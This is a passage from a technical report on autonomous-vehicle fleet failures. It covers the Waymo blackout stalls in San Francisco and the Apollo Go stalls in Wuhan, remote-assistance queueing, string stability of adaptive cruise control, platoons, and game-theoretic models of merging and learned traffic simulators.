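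Kopeikin applied the full method, STPA-Teaming, to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the controllers were meant to work as a team. Kopeikin and colleagues distinguish controllers that engineers designed together from those that first interact in the field. A company can draw the whole control structure for two of its own cars, but for the Waymo and the Cybercab in Austin, either company would have had to guess at the other's half.

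### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco one Saturday. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that more than 130,000 customers lost electricity. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, and several stopped at the same junctions.

Waymo gave its explanation three days later in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm the choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that staff fell behind, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.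 The confirmations fit the handbook's description of a procedure that becomes inadequate as conditions change.

When city officials urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. It resumed operations a day later, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

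CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports more figures from a city hearing in March. Waymo disclosed that about 70 people were on duty at any time to help its entire fleet. The city had reports of 63 cases in which cars stopped in junctions, but the true number of stalled cars may have been higher. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports that in January a Waymo lawyer declined to tell regulators how many cars had stalled because of slow confirmations, calling the number a trade secret.

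Even so, 63 stops would be less than 1% of the 7,000 crossings, so a test that scored each crossing separately would have given the cars a success rate of about 99%. Yet that night, according to Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, stalled Waymos hindered emergency vehicles on their way to the burning substation.

CBS News reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base, whereas Waymo says that requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Both could be true in different parts of the city. The difference matters for the remedy, because extra staff would shorten a backlog but would not help a car without a connection.

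Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, considered both possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, before Waymo gave its explanation. He also raises a third possibility, that staff could reach the cars but the cars' software rejected every manoeuvre they suggested. His main criticism concerns the images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff may need to free particular cars first, or several at once, to clear such a jam, and he argues that this is difficult if the company treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system. He suspects that the industry generally lacks good ways to rank and reassign requests when there are too many. Smith presents this as speculation. In its account, Waymo confirmed a backlog but did not explain how staff chose which requests to answer.

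Waymo announced three changes. It began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, promised better emergency procedures, and said it would update its training for police and fire crews. SFist reports that Waymo later described the software change as complete. The announced changes did not include more remote staff.

The software change should reduce the number of requests in the next blackout, but other events can stop many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) reports that the mayor contacted the state about it. In November, several more stalled when heavy rain flooded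 the streets, according to a local report relayed by Slashdot (*Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026). Neither event is known to have involved a backlog of requests.

### How a backlog holds cars in the street

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the backlog and the congestion affect each other. A company has 1,000 cars in service during a blackout. Each moving car sends a request once every 6 minutes on average and then waits for the answer. Staff can answer 120 requests a minute.

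If every car were moving, there would be about 167 requests a minute, so a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new requests, however, so the queue stops growing once the remaining cars send only 120 a minute. With $W$ cars waiting, that happens when

$$\frac{1000-W}{6}=120,\qquad\text{so}\qquad W=280.$$

The queue reaches most of this length within 15 minutes. Now suppose the stopped cars cause congestion, which creates more confusing situations and doubles the rate at which each moving car requests help. The 6 in the equation becomes a 3, and 640 cars end up waiting.

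| Time between requests from a moving car | Requests per minute if every car is moving | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100 | almost none | very short |
| 6 minutes | 167 | 280 | 2 min 20 s |
| 5 minutes | 200 | 400 | 3 min 20 s |
| 3 minutes | 333 | 640 | 5 min 20 s |

The table also shows how a fleet that seems to have enough staff can develop a lasting backlog. When each car sends one request every 10 minutes, staff have capacity to spare. Suppose a brief fault stops 400 cars, and the resulting congestion doubles the rate to one request every 5 minutes. The 600 cars still moving then send 120 requests a minute, which is the most staff can answer, so the queue of 400 remains after the fault is over.

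The calculation so far assumes that every answered car can drive away. If one answer in five goes to a car that is stuck behind another stopped car and has to ask again, staff free only 96 cars a minute. If each car makes a request every 6 minutes, 424 cars then wait instead of 280. Staff could avoid this loss by answering the car at the front of each blockage first, as Smith's criticism suggests. The company would need software that tracks which cars are blocking others, and some passengers would wait longer so that others could move.

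More staff would also shorten the queue. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 60 people can handle 120 requests a minute. Keeping up with 167 requests a minute takes 84 people, and keeping up with 333 takes 167, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. Waymo's staff of about 70 covered a fleet that Reuters put at more than 2,500 cars around the time of the outage, or roughly one person for every 36 cars. That may be ample when requests are scattered, since most cars need no help most of the time, but in a blackout many cars need help at once.

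### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, a larger group of cars stopped in Wuhan, in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, which had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Singh in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*.

Zhang (2026) writes in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* that police began receiving reports of stalled cars at about 8:57 p.m. In a statement the next morning, police said they had preliminarily found a system failure, confirmed that the passengers were safe and reported no injuries. A traffic police officer gave the figure of at least 100 cars in a video published by the news outlet The Paper, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

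凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese press article published 100 days after the incident, puts the number of stopped cars at 80 to 100 and reports several rear-end collisions. It also states that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a strategy of stopping where they were. The article gives no source for this explanation, and the police have not confirmed it. If it is right, it is unclear why the other 900 or so cars were not also reported as stopped. They may have been parked, kept their connection or stopped without being counted.

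Passengers' experiences of the emergency help also varied. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports one passenger's claim that the system repeatedly cut off his calls from the car's emergency button and that he needed more than 20 phone calls to reach customer service. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) includes an account of another passenger who reached someone within about 20 seconds, heard that there was a network fault, opened the door and walked away.

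Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. In July, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China had reinstated its authorisation for robotaxis after months of suspension. By early August, passengers could book rides in three of Wuhan's outlying districts, although some users in one district waited a long time without getting a car.

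An official at the city's transport bureau said on 2 April that the authorities would publish the findings of their investigation. When FintecDaily reviewed the case on 5 September, it reported no such findings, and Apollo Go had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. But the company had updated its terms of service in August to list network faults, lost communications and power failures among the risks that passengers accept.

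The Wuhan incident has no official cause, so it is weaker evidence than the San Francisco incident about what to fix. If the press accounts of a lost cloud connection are right, the queue calculation shows that staff would answer no requests, however many were on duty, and every car that needed an answer would stay where it was.

### When stopping is the hazard

An autonomous vehicle that can't continue safely is supposed to enter a *minimal risk condition*, which is often a stop. Stopping usually makes sense for a single car on a quiet street, but the cars in Wuhan reportedly stopped on ring roads, where the drivers behind had to steer around them.

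The term "minimal risk condition" comes from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation. Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum requirement for this condition, so that not every stop qualifies. He suggests that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. A level 3 system relies on a person to take over, whereas a level 4 system has to reach a safe state unaided.

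Whether stopping is the safest choice can also depend on what the rest of the fleet is doing. Suppose a car is unsure about a junction. It could drive to the kerb without help, at a risk of 1, in arbitrary units, or wait in the lane for staff to answer, at a risk of 0.5 per minute (both figures are invented). If staff answer in 20 seconds, waiting carries a risk of about 0.17 and is clearly safer. With 280 cars in the queue, the average wait is 2 minutes 20 seconds, so waiting carries a risk of 1.17 and the car should go to the kerb. After two hours, roughly how long some Wuhan passengers were reportedly trapped, the risk would have reached 60.

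An engineer who tests one car with an idle help desk will see only the 20-second wait and may conclude that stopping in the lane is always right. A better design would send each car the expected waiting time and have it treat a lost connection as a long wait. A draft Chinese national standard would likewise require the on-board system to cope when remote help fails. The drawback is that cars facing a long wait would have to drive a short way to the kerb unaided, in the same conditions that made them ask for help, and they would sometimes make mistakes. There also may not be enough kerb space if a hundred cars need it on the same road.

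### Measures and their costs

Two cars that are waiting for each other, a hazard caused by a clash of conventions, need a way to break the tie, and stopping in a better place does not provide one. Each car could wait for a random time and then back up if the road behind is clear, much as the robots in Li and colleagues' warehouse did. This takes time, and reversing on a narrow street endangers cyclists and anyone standing behind the car. It also works poorly if another maker's car responds by moving forward and closing the gap needed, so competitors would have to agree on the procedure. A direct telephone line between the companies' remote centres would require less agreement, but the street would stay blocked while two people decided which car should move.

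Another hazard is amplification, which can occur down a line of braking cars as well as in the queue's feedback loop. A company can interrupt that loop by taking cars out of service before the queue becomes long. In the calculation, staff who answer 120 requests a minute can support 720 cars if each car sends a request every 6 minutes, but only 360 if each sends one every 3 minutes. Waymo's pause reduced the number of active cars, but only after the streets had filled up. An earlier pause would have lost the company fares and taken rides away from people during an outage that had also halted public transport in several neighbourhoods. If the company sets the threshold for removing cars too low, it will lose fares and withhold rides on days when the queue would have cleared by itself.

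All the cars in a fleet may also depend on the same staff, mobile network, cloud platform or software. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. A second control room and network are expensive, and they help only if they don't share a weakness with the first. For example, two mobile networks whose masts draw power from the same substation can fail together. Cyprus Mail also quotes Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could disable the traffic signals, the networks and the control room at once, while the fire service needs clear roads.

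Stopped cars are most frustrating when they block the people coming to move them. A company can station recovery crews around the city and give police a way to move a stalled car. The crews would be idle most of the time, and a control that lets an officer move a car could also let a thief move it. Smith argues that cities' emergency crews already subsidise the companies by dealing with their stalled cars, so giving those crews more unpaid work would extend that subsidy. A staffed emergency line costs far less. On the night of the San Francisco outage, city officials struggled to reach Waymo until the mayor phoned personally, and the company has since apologised.

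## Modelling how a disturbance grows along a line of vehicles

In the imaginary robotaxi fleet, the backlog sustained itself because stopped cars led other cars to ask for help. A line of moving cars can also amplify a disturbance, even if none of them is faulty. One driver touches the brake, each car behind slows slightly more than the one ahead, and far enough back traffic stops. A car can contribute to this even if it settles smoothly behind a single leader, which is all most single-vehicle tests check.

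### Following one car

*Adaptive cruise control* holds a speed that the driver has set and slows the car to keep its distance when there is slower traffic ahead. A simple version sets the car's acceleration by the rule

$$\dot v = k_p\,(g-hv)+k_v\,(v_{\text{ahead}}-v),$$

where $g$ is the gap to the car ahead, $v$ the car's own speed and $h$ the *time gap*, the number of seconds the car should take to cover the gap. At 25 metres per second and $h=1$ second, the car aims for a gap of 25 metres. The numbers $k_p$ and $k_v$, called gains, set how strongly the car responds to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed.

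This example uses invented gains of $k_p=0.2$ and $k_v=0.4$, with $h=1$. If the car ahead slows from 25 to 24 metres per second and holds that speed, the follower also slows, overshoots a little and settles within about 15 seconds. This settling is called *local stability*, and this controller has it whenever both gains are positive.

*String stability* means that a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes down a line of vehicles. It is a stronger requirement, and this car does not meet it.

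### Deriving the test

Suppose the speed of the car ahead rises and falls in a small, steady ripple with frequency $\omega$, in radians per second. The follower's speed then ripples at the same frequency but by a different amount. The gap changes at the rate $v_{\text{ahead}}-v$, so differentiating the rule once leaves an equation in the two speeds alone. Solving it for a ripple gives the ratio $R$ of the follower's swing to the leader's:

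$$R^2=\frac{k_p^2+k_v^2\omega^2}{(k_p-\omega^2)^2+(k_v+k_ph)^2\omega^2}.$$

The ripple does not grow if the bottom of this fraction is at least as large as the top. Subtracting the top from the bottom and dividing by $\omega^2$ turns that condition into

$$\omega^2+k_p\,(k_ph^2+2k_vh-2)\ge 0.$$

Very slow ripples, with $\omega$ close to zero, are the hardest to satisfy. The condition therefore holds at every frequency exactly when

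$$k_ph^2+2k_vh\ge 2.$$

*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) gives an equivalent condition for a wider family of controllers. The table shows the test applied to the invented gains.

| Time gap $h$ | $k_ph^2+2k_vh$ | Growth of the worst ripple per car | Size after ten cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 0.55 | 23.5% | 8.2 times |
| 1 s | 1.0 | 10.6% | 2.7 times |
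| 1.5 s | 1.65 | 1.4% | 1.15 times |
| 2 s | 2.4 | none | no larger |

At a time gap of 1 second, a swing of 1 metre per second in the leader's speed becomes 1.1 metres per second in the first follower, an increase that would look harmless to an engineer who tests only that car. The gaps between cars also swing, and the equation predicts that by the 28th car this swing exceeds 25 metres, which is the whole gap. Real cars would brake harder than the rule prescribes before that happened, but drivers or software far back in the line would still be making emergency stops because of a small change in speed that they never saw.

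Whether a ripple grows also depends on how long it takes to complete a cycle. With a 1-second time gap, ripples with a cycle of about 21 seconds grow most, while those with a cycle shorter than about 14 seconds shrink. A track test that used only quick dabs of the brake could miss the growth. The same effect may explain a result in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), where the model of a 2015 electric car was string unstable, yet lines of moderate length damped some disturbances.

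### What a stable line costs

With these gains, a time gap of about 1.74 seconds is just enough. Longer time gaps reduce road capacity, however. If cars are 5 metres long and travel at 25 metres per second, a lane carries 3,000 cars an hour at a 1-second time gap but only about 1,850 at 1.74 seconds.

A maker could instead keep the 1-second gap and raise $k_v$ to 0.9, which also brings the sum to 2. The car would then react sharply to every small change in the speed of the car ahead, and passengers would feel it. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability of commercial systems to makers' preference for comfort and smooth driving, which makes the systems slow to respond.

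If the car's measurements of the gap and of the leader's speed arrive $\tau$ seconds late, the minimum sum rises to $2+2\tau(k_v+k_ph)$. With a half-second delay, the car with a 2-second time gap needs 2.8 but has only 2.4, so its worst ripple grows by about 1.7% per car.

In a line of different cars, the ratios multiply at each frequency. If cars with 1-second and 2-second time gaps alternate, the 21-second ripple shrinks slightly over each pair, but a ripple of about 34 seconds grows by 2.6% per pair. But if no design has a ratio above one at any frequency, no mixture of those designs will amplify a ripple, whatever their order. Makers can therefore check this property without one another's cars, which they could not do for emergency braking between unlike cars.

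### Tests of cruise control on the road

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of seven 2018 car models from two makers. A lead car drove set speed patterns, such as alternating between 55 and 49 miles per hour, holding each speed for at least 30 seconds, while the test car followed on adaptive cruise control. The researchers recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving and fitted the rule above, with a sensing delay added, to each car.

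All seven cars were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following distances. Ignoring the delay, the fitted values give sums between about 0.3 and 0.9 in the test above. The longer setting raises the sum for every car, but it stays well below 2.

The researchers then put seven identical cars behind a leader, all at the shortest setting. When the leader slowed from 50 to 44 miles per hour, each follower braked more than the one before. The last slowed by about 25 miles per hour, an average growth of 23% per car. Its speed fell below the minimum for its cruise control, which switched off mid-slowdown and left the driver in charge. The fitted model had understated the danger, predicting that the last car would slow only to about 33 miles per hour.

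Later tests gave consistent results, according to Korbmacher and colleagues. Makridis and colleagues ran five cars from four makers on a Swedish track and measured response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. Knoop and colleagues drove seven cars in a line for almost 500 kilometres on public roads, and found that lines of more than three or four cars became unstable enough to risk collisions.

Human drivers amplify disturbances too. In a 2008 experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues, 22 evenly spaced cars on a circular track formed a traffic jam without any obstacle. Cruise control may amplify disturbances more, but this is less settled. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that it often does, while Gunter and colleagues made no comparison with human drivers and warned that commercial systems might still outperform them.

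### One car that smooths the traffic

A car built for the purpose can damp stop-and-go waves. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put 21 or 22 cars on a ring 260 metres around and told the drivers to close any gap that opened. Stop-and-go waves appeared each time. One car then switched to holding roughly the average speed of the traffic, letting the gap in front of it absorb the wave.

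In one run, software held a speed that an outside observer chose. In another, a trained driver did the same. In a third, the software calculated the average speed itself.

| Who set the speed of the one car | Variation in speed | Hard braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with a speed from an observer | −81% | −99% | +14% |
| Trained driver, with a speed from an observer | −50% | −76% | +10% |
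| Software alone | −55% | −74% | −2.5% |

The figures compare traffic with a wave against the best stretch of controlled driving in each run, so they somewhat overstate the method's benefit. The method also depended on the chosen speed. The wave almost vanished at 7.5 metres per second but came back at 8, which was slightly faster than the traffic could go. In the run where the software needed no outside help, the number of cars getting through fell slightly.

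The CIRCLES project, led by several US universities, tested the idea on a working freeway in November 2022. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes 100 cars of three makes on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where cameras tracked every vehicle along four miles of road. A central planner sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. In 97 of the cars, an onboard computer then adjusted the factory cruise control by electronically pressing its buttons. The cruise control has three settings for the time gap to the car ahead, roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds. The Department of Energy's summary, *CIRCLES*, reports that the controlled cars made up more than 2% of local traffic.

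One part of the trial tested a single controlled car in one of the freeway's four lanes. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that the car reduced both the oscillations and the differences in speed between vehicles. Korbmacher and colleagues also report a benefit from the controller that the larger fleet used. The size of the effect is harder to establish than on the ring, because nobody can rerun the same rush hour without the controlled cars.

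### What this means for driverless cars

In their 2025 review, Korbmacher and colleagues agree that commercial cruise control is not string stable. But the review's newest experiments on commercial systems date from 2021, so this conclusion is based on cars that are now at least five years old.

Every car in these experiments had a person at the wheel, including the "autonomous" car on the ring, which a driver steered. A driverless car's planning software chooses its own gap and may respond to traffic several cars ahead, so neither the fitted gains nor the conclusion applies to it. It could do better than cruise control, or worse if its forecasts make it brake for slowdowns that never come.

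A car's maker can use a two-car test to find out whether the car amplifies changes in the speed of the vehicle ahead. The lead car speeds up and slows down in cycles lasting from about 10 seconds to a minute, and the engineer compares the size of the two cars' speed swings at each frequency. The following car fails if its swings are larger than the lead car's at any frequency, even if the ride is comfortable. The engineer should repeat the test at several speeds and after any software update that changes how the car follows.

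Cars that keep traffic smooth on a small ring might still amplify a slow ripple along a freeway. Only waves that fit a whole number of times around the ring can persist there, and a small ring leaves out the slowest ones. *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the usual test for whether a disturbance grows is stricter than a ring needs, except when the number of vehicles is extremely large.

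### Linking the cars by radio

Cars that drive in close formation are called a *platoon*. With radar alone, a car detects that the car ahead is braking only after that car's speed and the gap between them have begun to change. *Cooperative adaptive cruise control* adds a radio link through which each car sends its acceleration to the car behind.

Suppose the follower adds a fraction $k_a$ of the leader's acceleration to its own, and the message arrives at once. The same derivation then gives

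$$k_ph^2+2k_vh\ge 2(1-k_a).$$

With $k_a=0.8$, the required sum falls from 2 to 0.4. The car with a time gap of 0.6 seconds, which did worst in the first table, now meets the requirement, with a sum of 0.55.

Experiments support this, though with few cars. Korbmacher and colleagues report that Bu and colleagues cut the time gap between cars from 1.1–2.2 seconds to 0.6 seconds by linking them. Milanés and Shladover compared the linked and radar systems in the same four cars and found only the linked one string stable. Gong and colleagues found that a link to the car immediately ahead brings much of the benefit, so a platoon need not link every car to every other.

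The short gap is safe only while messages arrive. If the link fails, $k_a$ drops to zero and the required sum returns to 2, while the cars are still 0.6 seconds apart. The worst ripple then grows by 23.5% per car. To become stable on radar alone, each car must widen its gap to 1.74 seconds, which adds 28.5 metres at 25 metres per second.

If a single radio fails, one car can fall back fairly gently, but if interference cuts off all ten followers in a platoon at once, the last must fall back 285 metres relative to the leader. To do so within 30 seconds, it would have to drive 9.5 metres per second slower than the leader, which would seriously disturb the traffic behind. Taking two minutes would be smoother but would leave the platoon unstable for longer. A platoon's safety case therefore needs a test in which all the links fail together, preferably while the leader is braking.

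The CIRCLES cars relied less on communication. Their factory cruise control maintained the distance to the car ahead, so losing the connection to the planner should have reduced the smoothing without leaving the cars too close together. Korbmacher and colleagues are unsure whether linked cruise control will become widespread soon, partly because it would require changes to roads and regulations.

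### Where the model stops

The equation describes small disturbances. It has no limit on how hard a car can brake and no speed at which the cruise control switches off, so it can't show whether two unlike cars would collide in an emergency stop. Even for small disturbances, the test covers only steady ripples, and a follower that passes it may still overshoot after a single dip. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a stricter condition, *overdamped string stability*, under which a disturbance dies away down the line without oscillating. With the invented gains, this condition requires a time gap of 2.5 seconds.

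The model also has only one lane. In Knoop and colleagues' road trial, other drivers kept cutting into the line, and each cut-in shortens a gap and starts a new disturbance. Cars can also pass on sideways errors. If each car follows the path of the one in front because it can't see the lane markings, a small drift by the leader may grow down the line. Li, Darbha and Zhou (2026) propose a definition and two controllers for this problem in *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons*. They say researchers have studied it far less than changes in speed.

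An engineer must also know the gains of the vehicles' controllers. Manufacturers keep these confidential, so Gunter and colleagues had to infer them from how the vehicles behaved, and their model underestimated how much a disturbance grew along the real line. A safety argument that relies on fitted gains should leave a margin for such errors.

Finally, a car in the model can only speed up or slow down in response to the car ahead. A driver joining a freeway also chooses whether to merge in front of another car or behind it, partly by guessing what the other driver will do.

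## Modelling vehicles that respond to one another's choices

Engineers can test how a new car merges by replaying recordings of real traffic, which contain thousands of merges, but the other drivers in the replay do not respond to the new car. They were reacting to the vehicle that recorded them, and they repeat the same movements even when the car under test behaves differently.

### Recorded traffic and reacting traffic

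A test that replays recorded traffic can produce unrealistic collisions because the recorded cars don't react to the vehicle under test. Suppose the original driver passed a pedestrian at the kerb at 15 metres per second, with another car 15 metres behind. The vehicle under test is more careful and slows to 10 metres per second. The car behind continues at its recorded speed and hits it about three seconds later, although any attentive driver would have braked.

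Researchers therefore often separate the collisions that the tested vehicle caused from the rest. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested driving software among replayed road users in 10,000 scenes. One version collided in 2.0% of them but was at fault in only 0.7%. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) examined all 15 of its software's collisions in 1,118 scenes of nuPlan, a widely used planning test. The researchers blamed sensor noise or a faulty starting position for nine. In four more, a pedestrian who could not react walked into the car while it was stationary or swerving, and in the last two another road user had disobeyed a traffic light. The researchers were judging their own software, so an outsider might have been less lenient.

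A replay can also hide collisions. In the original recording, an oncoming driver might have slowed because the car waiting to turn across the road signalled and crept forward. If the vehicle under test turns without doing either, the replayed car still slows, and the test records a safe turn. A real driver might not have slowed, and the two vehicles might have collided.

In a *closed-loop test*, the surrounding traffic reacts to the vehicle under test. The simplest reacting cars follow a formula, most often the *intelligent driver model*:

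$$\dot v=a-a\,(v/v_{\text{want}})^{n}-a\,(g_{\text{want}}/g)^{2}.$$

Here $\dot v$ is the car's acceleration, $v$ its speed, $v_{\text{want}}$ the speed its driver wants, $g$ the gap ahead and $g_{\text{want}}$ the gap the driver wants. The car accelerates at up to $a$ and eases off as it nears the wanted speed or gap. The value of $n$ sets how close the car gets to the wanted speed before it eases off.

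Simulated cars that respond to other vehicles can make driving look safer than it is. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes a simulation in which one of these cars followed another that braked on command. With the default settings, the cars never touched, because the model keeps such large gaps. The researchers had to vary the settings from timid to aggressive, and include the short gaps that real drivers leave, before the simulation could show any risk.

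### Why a cautious robot can freeze

A robot in a crowd that forecasts everyone else's movements before choosing its own path can end up with no path that it rates as safe, so it stops or wanders. Trautman and Krause described this in 2010 and called it the *freezing robot problem*.

In an invented example, a driverless car is trying to merge onto a main road where traffic leaves 40 metres between cars. The car is 5 metres long and its software requires 20 metres clear both in front and behind, so it needs a gap of 45 metres. If every driver holds speed, no gap is long enough, and the car waits at the end of the slip road until the traffic thins. A human driver would indicate and edge over. The driver behind would slow by 1 metre per second, and five seconds later the gap would be 45 metres.

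The software needs to predict what the others will do if the car starts to move over, which means modelling both parties' movements together. As Trautman and Krause argued, even perfect forecasts of what the others will do if the car stays where it is would not help.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested a well-known predict-first planner. It assumes everyone nearby will keep their current speed and direction for four seconds, tries 15 candidate paths and takes the best. On nuPlan's mostly routine scenes, it scores 92 out of 100, ahead of several planners that learned from data. On 1,000 busier scenes, it scored 34 among aggressive cars and 17 among cautious ones, because cars that kept giving way blocked its path. The planner also can't change lanes, which partly explains the low scores.

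Distelzweig and colleagues tested cautious, normal and aggressive versions of the same driving software in those scenes, and the cautious version collided slightly more often than the normal one. They think its hesitation in dense traffic caused the extra conflicts.

### A merge as a game

Game theory describes situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. A game has *players*, the *actions* each can take and a *payoff* to each player for every combination of actions. In this illustrative merge, the players are a car on the main road and a car joining it, and each can go or yield. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the main-road car.

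| | Merging car goes | Merging car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Main-road car goes | −100, −100 | 2, 0 |
| Main-road car yields | 0, 2 | −1, −1 |

An *equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Two equilibria here give each car a fixed action. In one, the main-road car goes and the merging car yields. The merging car would lower its payoff from 0 to −100 by going, and the main-road car would lower its payoff from 2 to −1 by yielding. In the other, the merging car goes and the main-road car yields, and again neither can gain by switching. These are two different conventions, and the payoffs favour neither.

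A third equilibrium has both cars choosing at random. Suppose the other car goes with probability $q$. Going then pays $2(1-q)-100q$ on average and yielding pays $-(1-q)$. The two are equal when

$$q=\frac{3}{103}\approx 0.029.$$

Both cars go in $q^2$ of meetings, about one in 1,200. Both yield in 94% of meetings, so in this equilibrium the cars mostly wait for each other. If they keep trying with the same probability of going until at least one moves, they need about 17 attempts on average, and one meeting in 68 ends with both going. If a designer raises the penalty for a crash from 100 to 1,000, each car goes about a tenth as often, and both wait 99% of the time.

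Drivers rarely choose at the same instant. A *leader-follower game* models this by having one player move first and the other respond. Sadigh and colleagues (2016) built a car that plans this way. Their software uses examples of driving to estimate what a human driver cares about, predicts how the driver would respond to each of the car's possible manoeuvres, and picks the manoeuvre whose likely response best serves the car's goals. In a driving simulator, the car could slow people down by moving in ahead of them. At a junction, it backed up a little so that the human would go first.

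This removes the freezing problem, because the car can predict that people will make room. It also relies heavily on that prediction. If the other driver yields to the car's move with probability $r$, the payoffs above give going an expected payoff of $2r-100(1-r)$, which is better than letting the other driver go only when $r$ exceeds 98%. Two cars that both plan as leaders do even worse, since each predicts that the other will yield and both go. The method was designed for one automated car among people, who do not usually plan the same way.

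### Two developers, two conventions

Suppose two developers train their cars separately. The first developer's cars learn to give way to traffic on the main road, and the second's learn to give way to the merging car. Both conventions are equilibria, so neither developer finds a fault when it tests its cars with one another.

| On the main road | Merging | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First developer's car | First developer's car | Main-road car goes first |
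| Second developer's car | Second developer's car | Merging car goes first |
| First developer's car | Second developer's car | Both go and collide |
| Second developer's car | First developer's car | Both yield and neither moves |

If each developer makes half the cars on the road and the cars meet at random, both cars go in a quarter of meetings and both wait in another quarter. Sensors and emergency brakes would turn many of the collisions into hard stops, but they would not resolve the deadlocks.

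*Other-Play* (Hu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with a cooperative game involving ten levers. Two players who have never played together each pull a lever, and they score only if they pull the same one. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1 point, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. Software that trains with a copy of itself will settle on any one of the nine, so when it is paired with software that trained separately, the two match about one time in nine. Other-Play shuffles the nine interchangeable levers during training, so the only dependable choice is the tenth, which scores slightly less but which a stranger can also identify.

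The merge has no equivalent of the odd lever, because its payoffs are the same for both cars. Training that shuffled "main road" and "slip road" as though they were interchangeable labels would therefore rule out both conventions, and the best two identical cars could do is each go about 2% of the time. The designers have to tell the software that the difference between the roads matters, just as a give-way line marks it for people. Later work such as *ConventionPlay* looks at software that adapts to its partner. That suits a card game better than a merge, where a car may have two or three seconds to find out which convention the other is following and a wrong guess can cause a crash.

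### Traffic that learns from recordings

A game with two actions can't reproduce a real junction. *Learned traffic simulators* come closer, because they learn behaviour from recordings of people. A widely used one, SMART, works like a language model. It divides motion into standard half-second pieces and learns from recordings which piece tends to come next in a given situation. In use, it chooses the next piece for every road user at once, moves them all, and repeats. Its cars can therefore respond when the vehicle under test does something that isn't in the recording.

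*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) introduced the best-known test of how realistic such traffic is, which Waymo runs. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the simulator receives one second of real traffic and has to produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds. There is only one real future to compare them with, so the score measures how probable the simulator made that future. If 16 of the 32 simulated versions of a car are in the same speed band as the real car, its speed was about 50% likely. If none are in that band, the likelihood is close to zero, even if all 32 are driving sensibly.

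The challenge repeats this for acceleration, turning, the distance to other road users and the road edge, the time to a collision, and whether anyone collides, leaves the road or passes a red light. It then takes a weighted average to get a single realism score between 0 and 1. Entrants must keep the software for the automated car separate from the software for everyone else, so that developers could later test a new version of the car in the same traffic.

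A perfect realism score is out of reach, since even recorded traffic got only 0.80 when Distelzweig and colleagues scored it against itself. Random motion scored 0.41, the intelligent driver model 0.67 and SMART 0.74. The best results of 2026 are very close together. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports 0.7865 for a simulator that only imitates recordings, and 0.7857 for *RLFTSim* (2026), whose training rewards the simulator for raising its realism score. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists another entrant, SMART-R1, at 0.7855. These figures use a newer version of the score than the 0.80 does, so they don't show that simulators have reached 98% of the highest achievable score. Waymo's *Challenges* states that the company is holding no formal contest this year but is keeping the leaderboards open.

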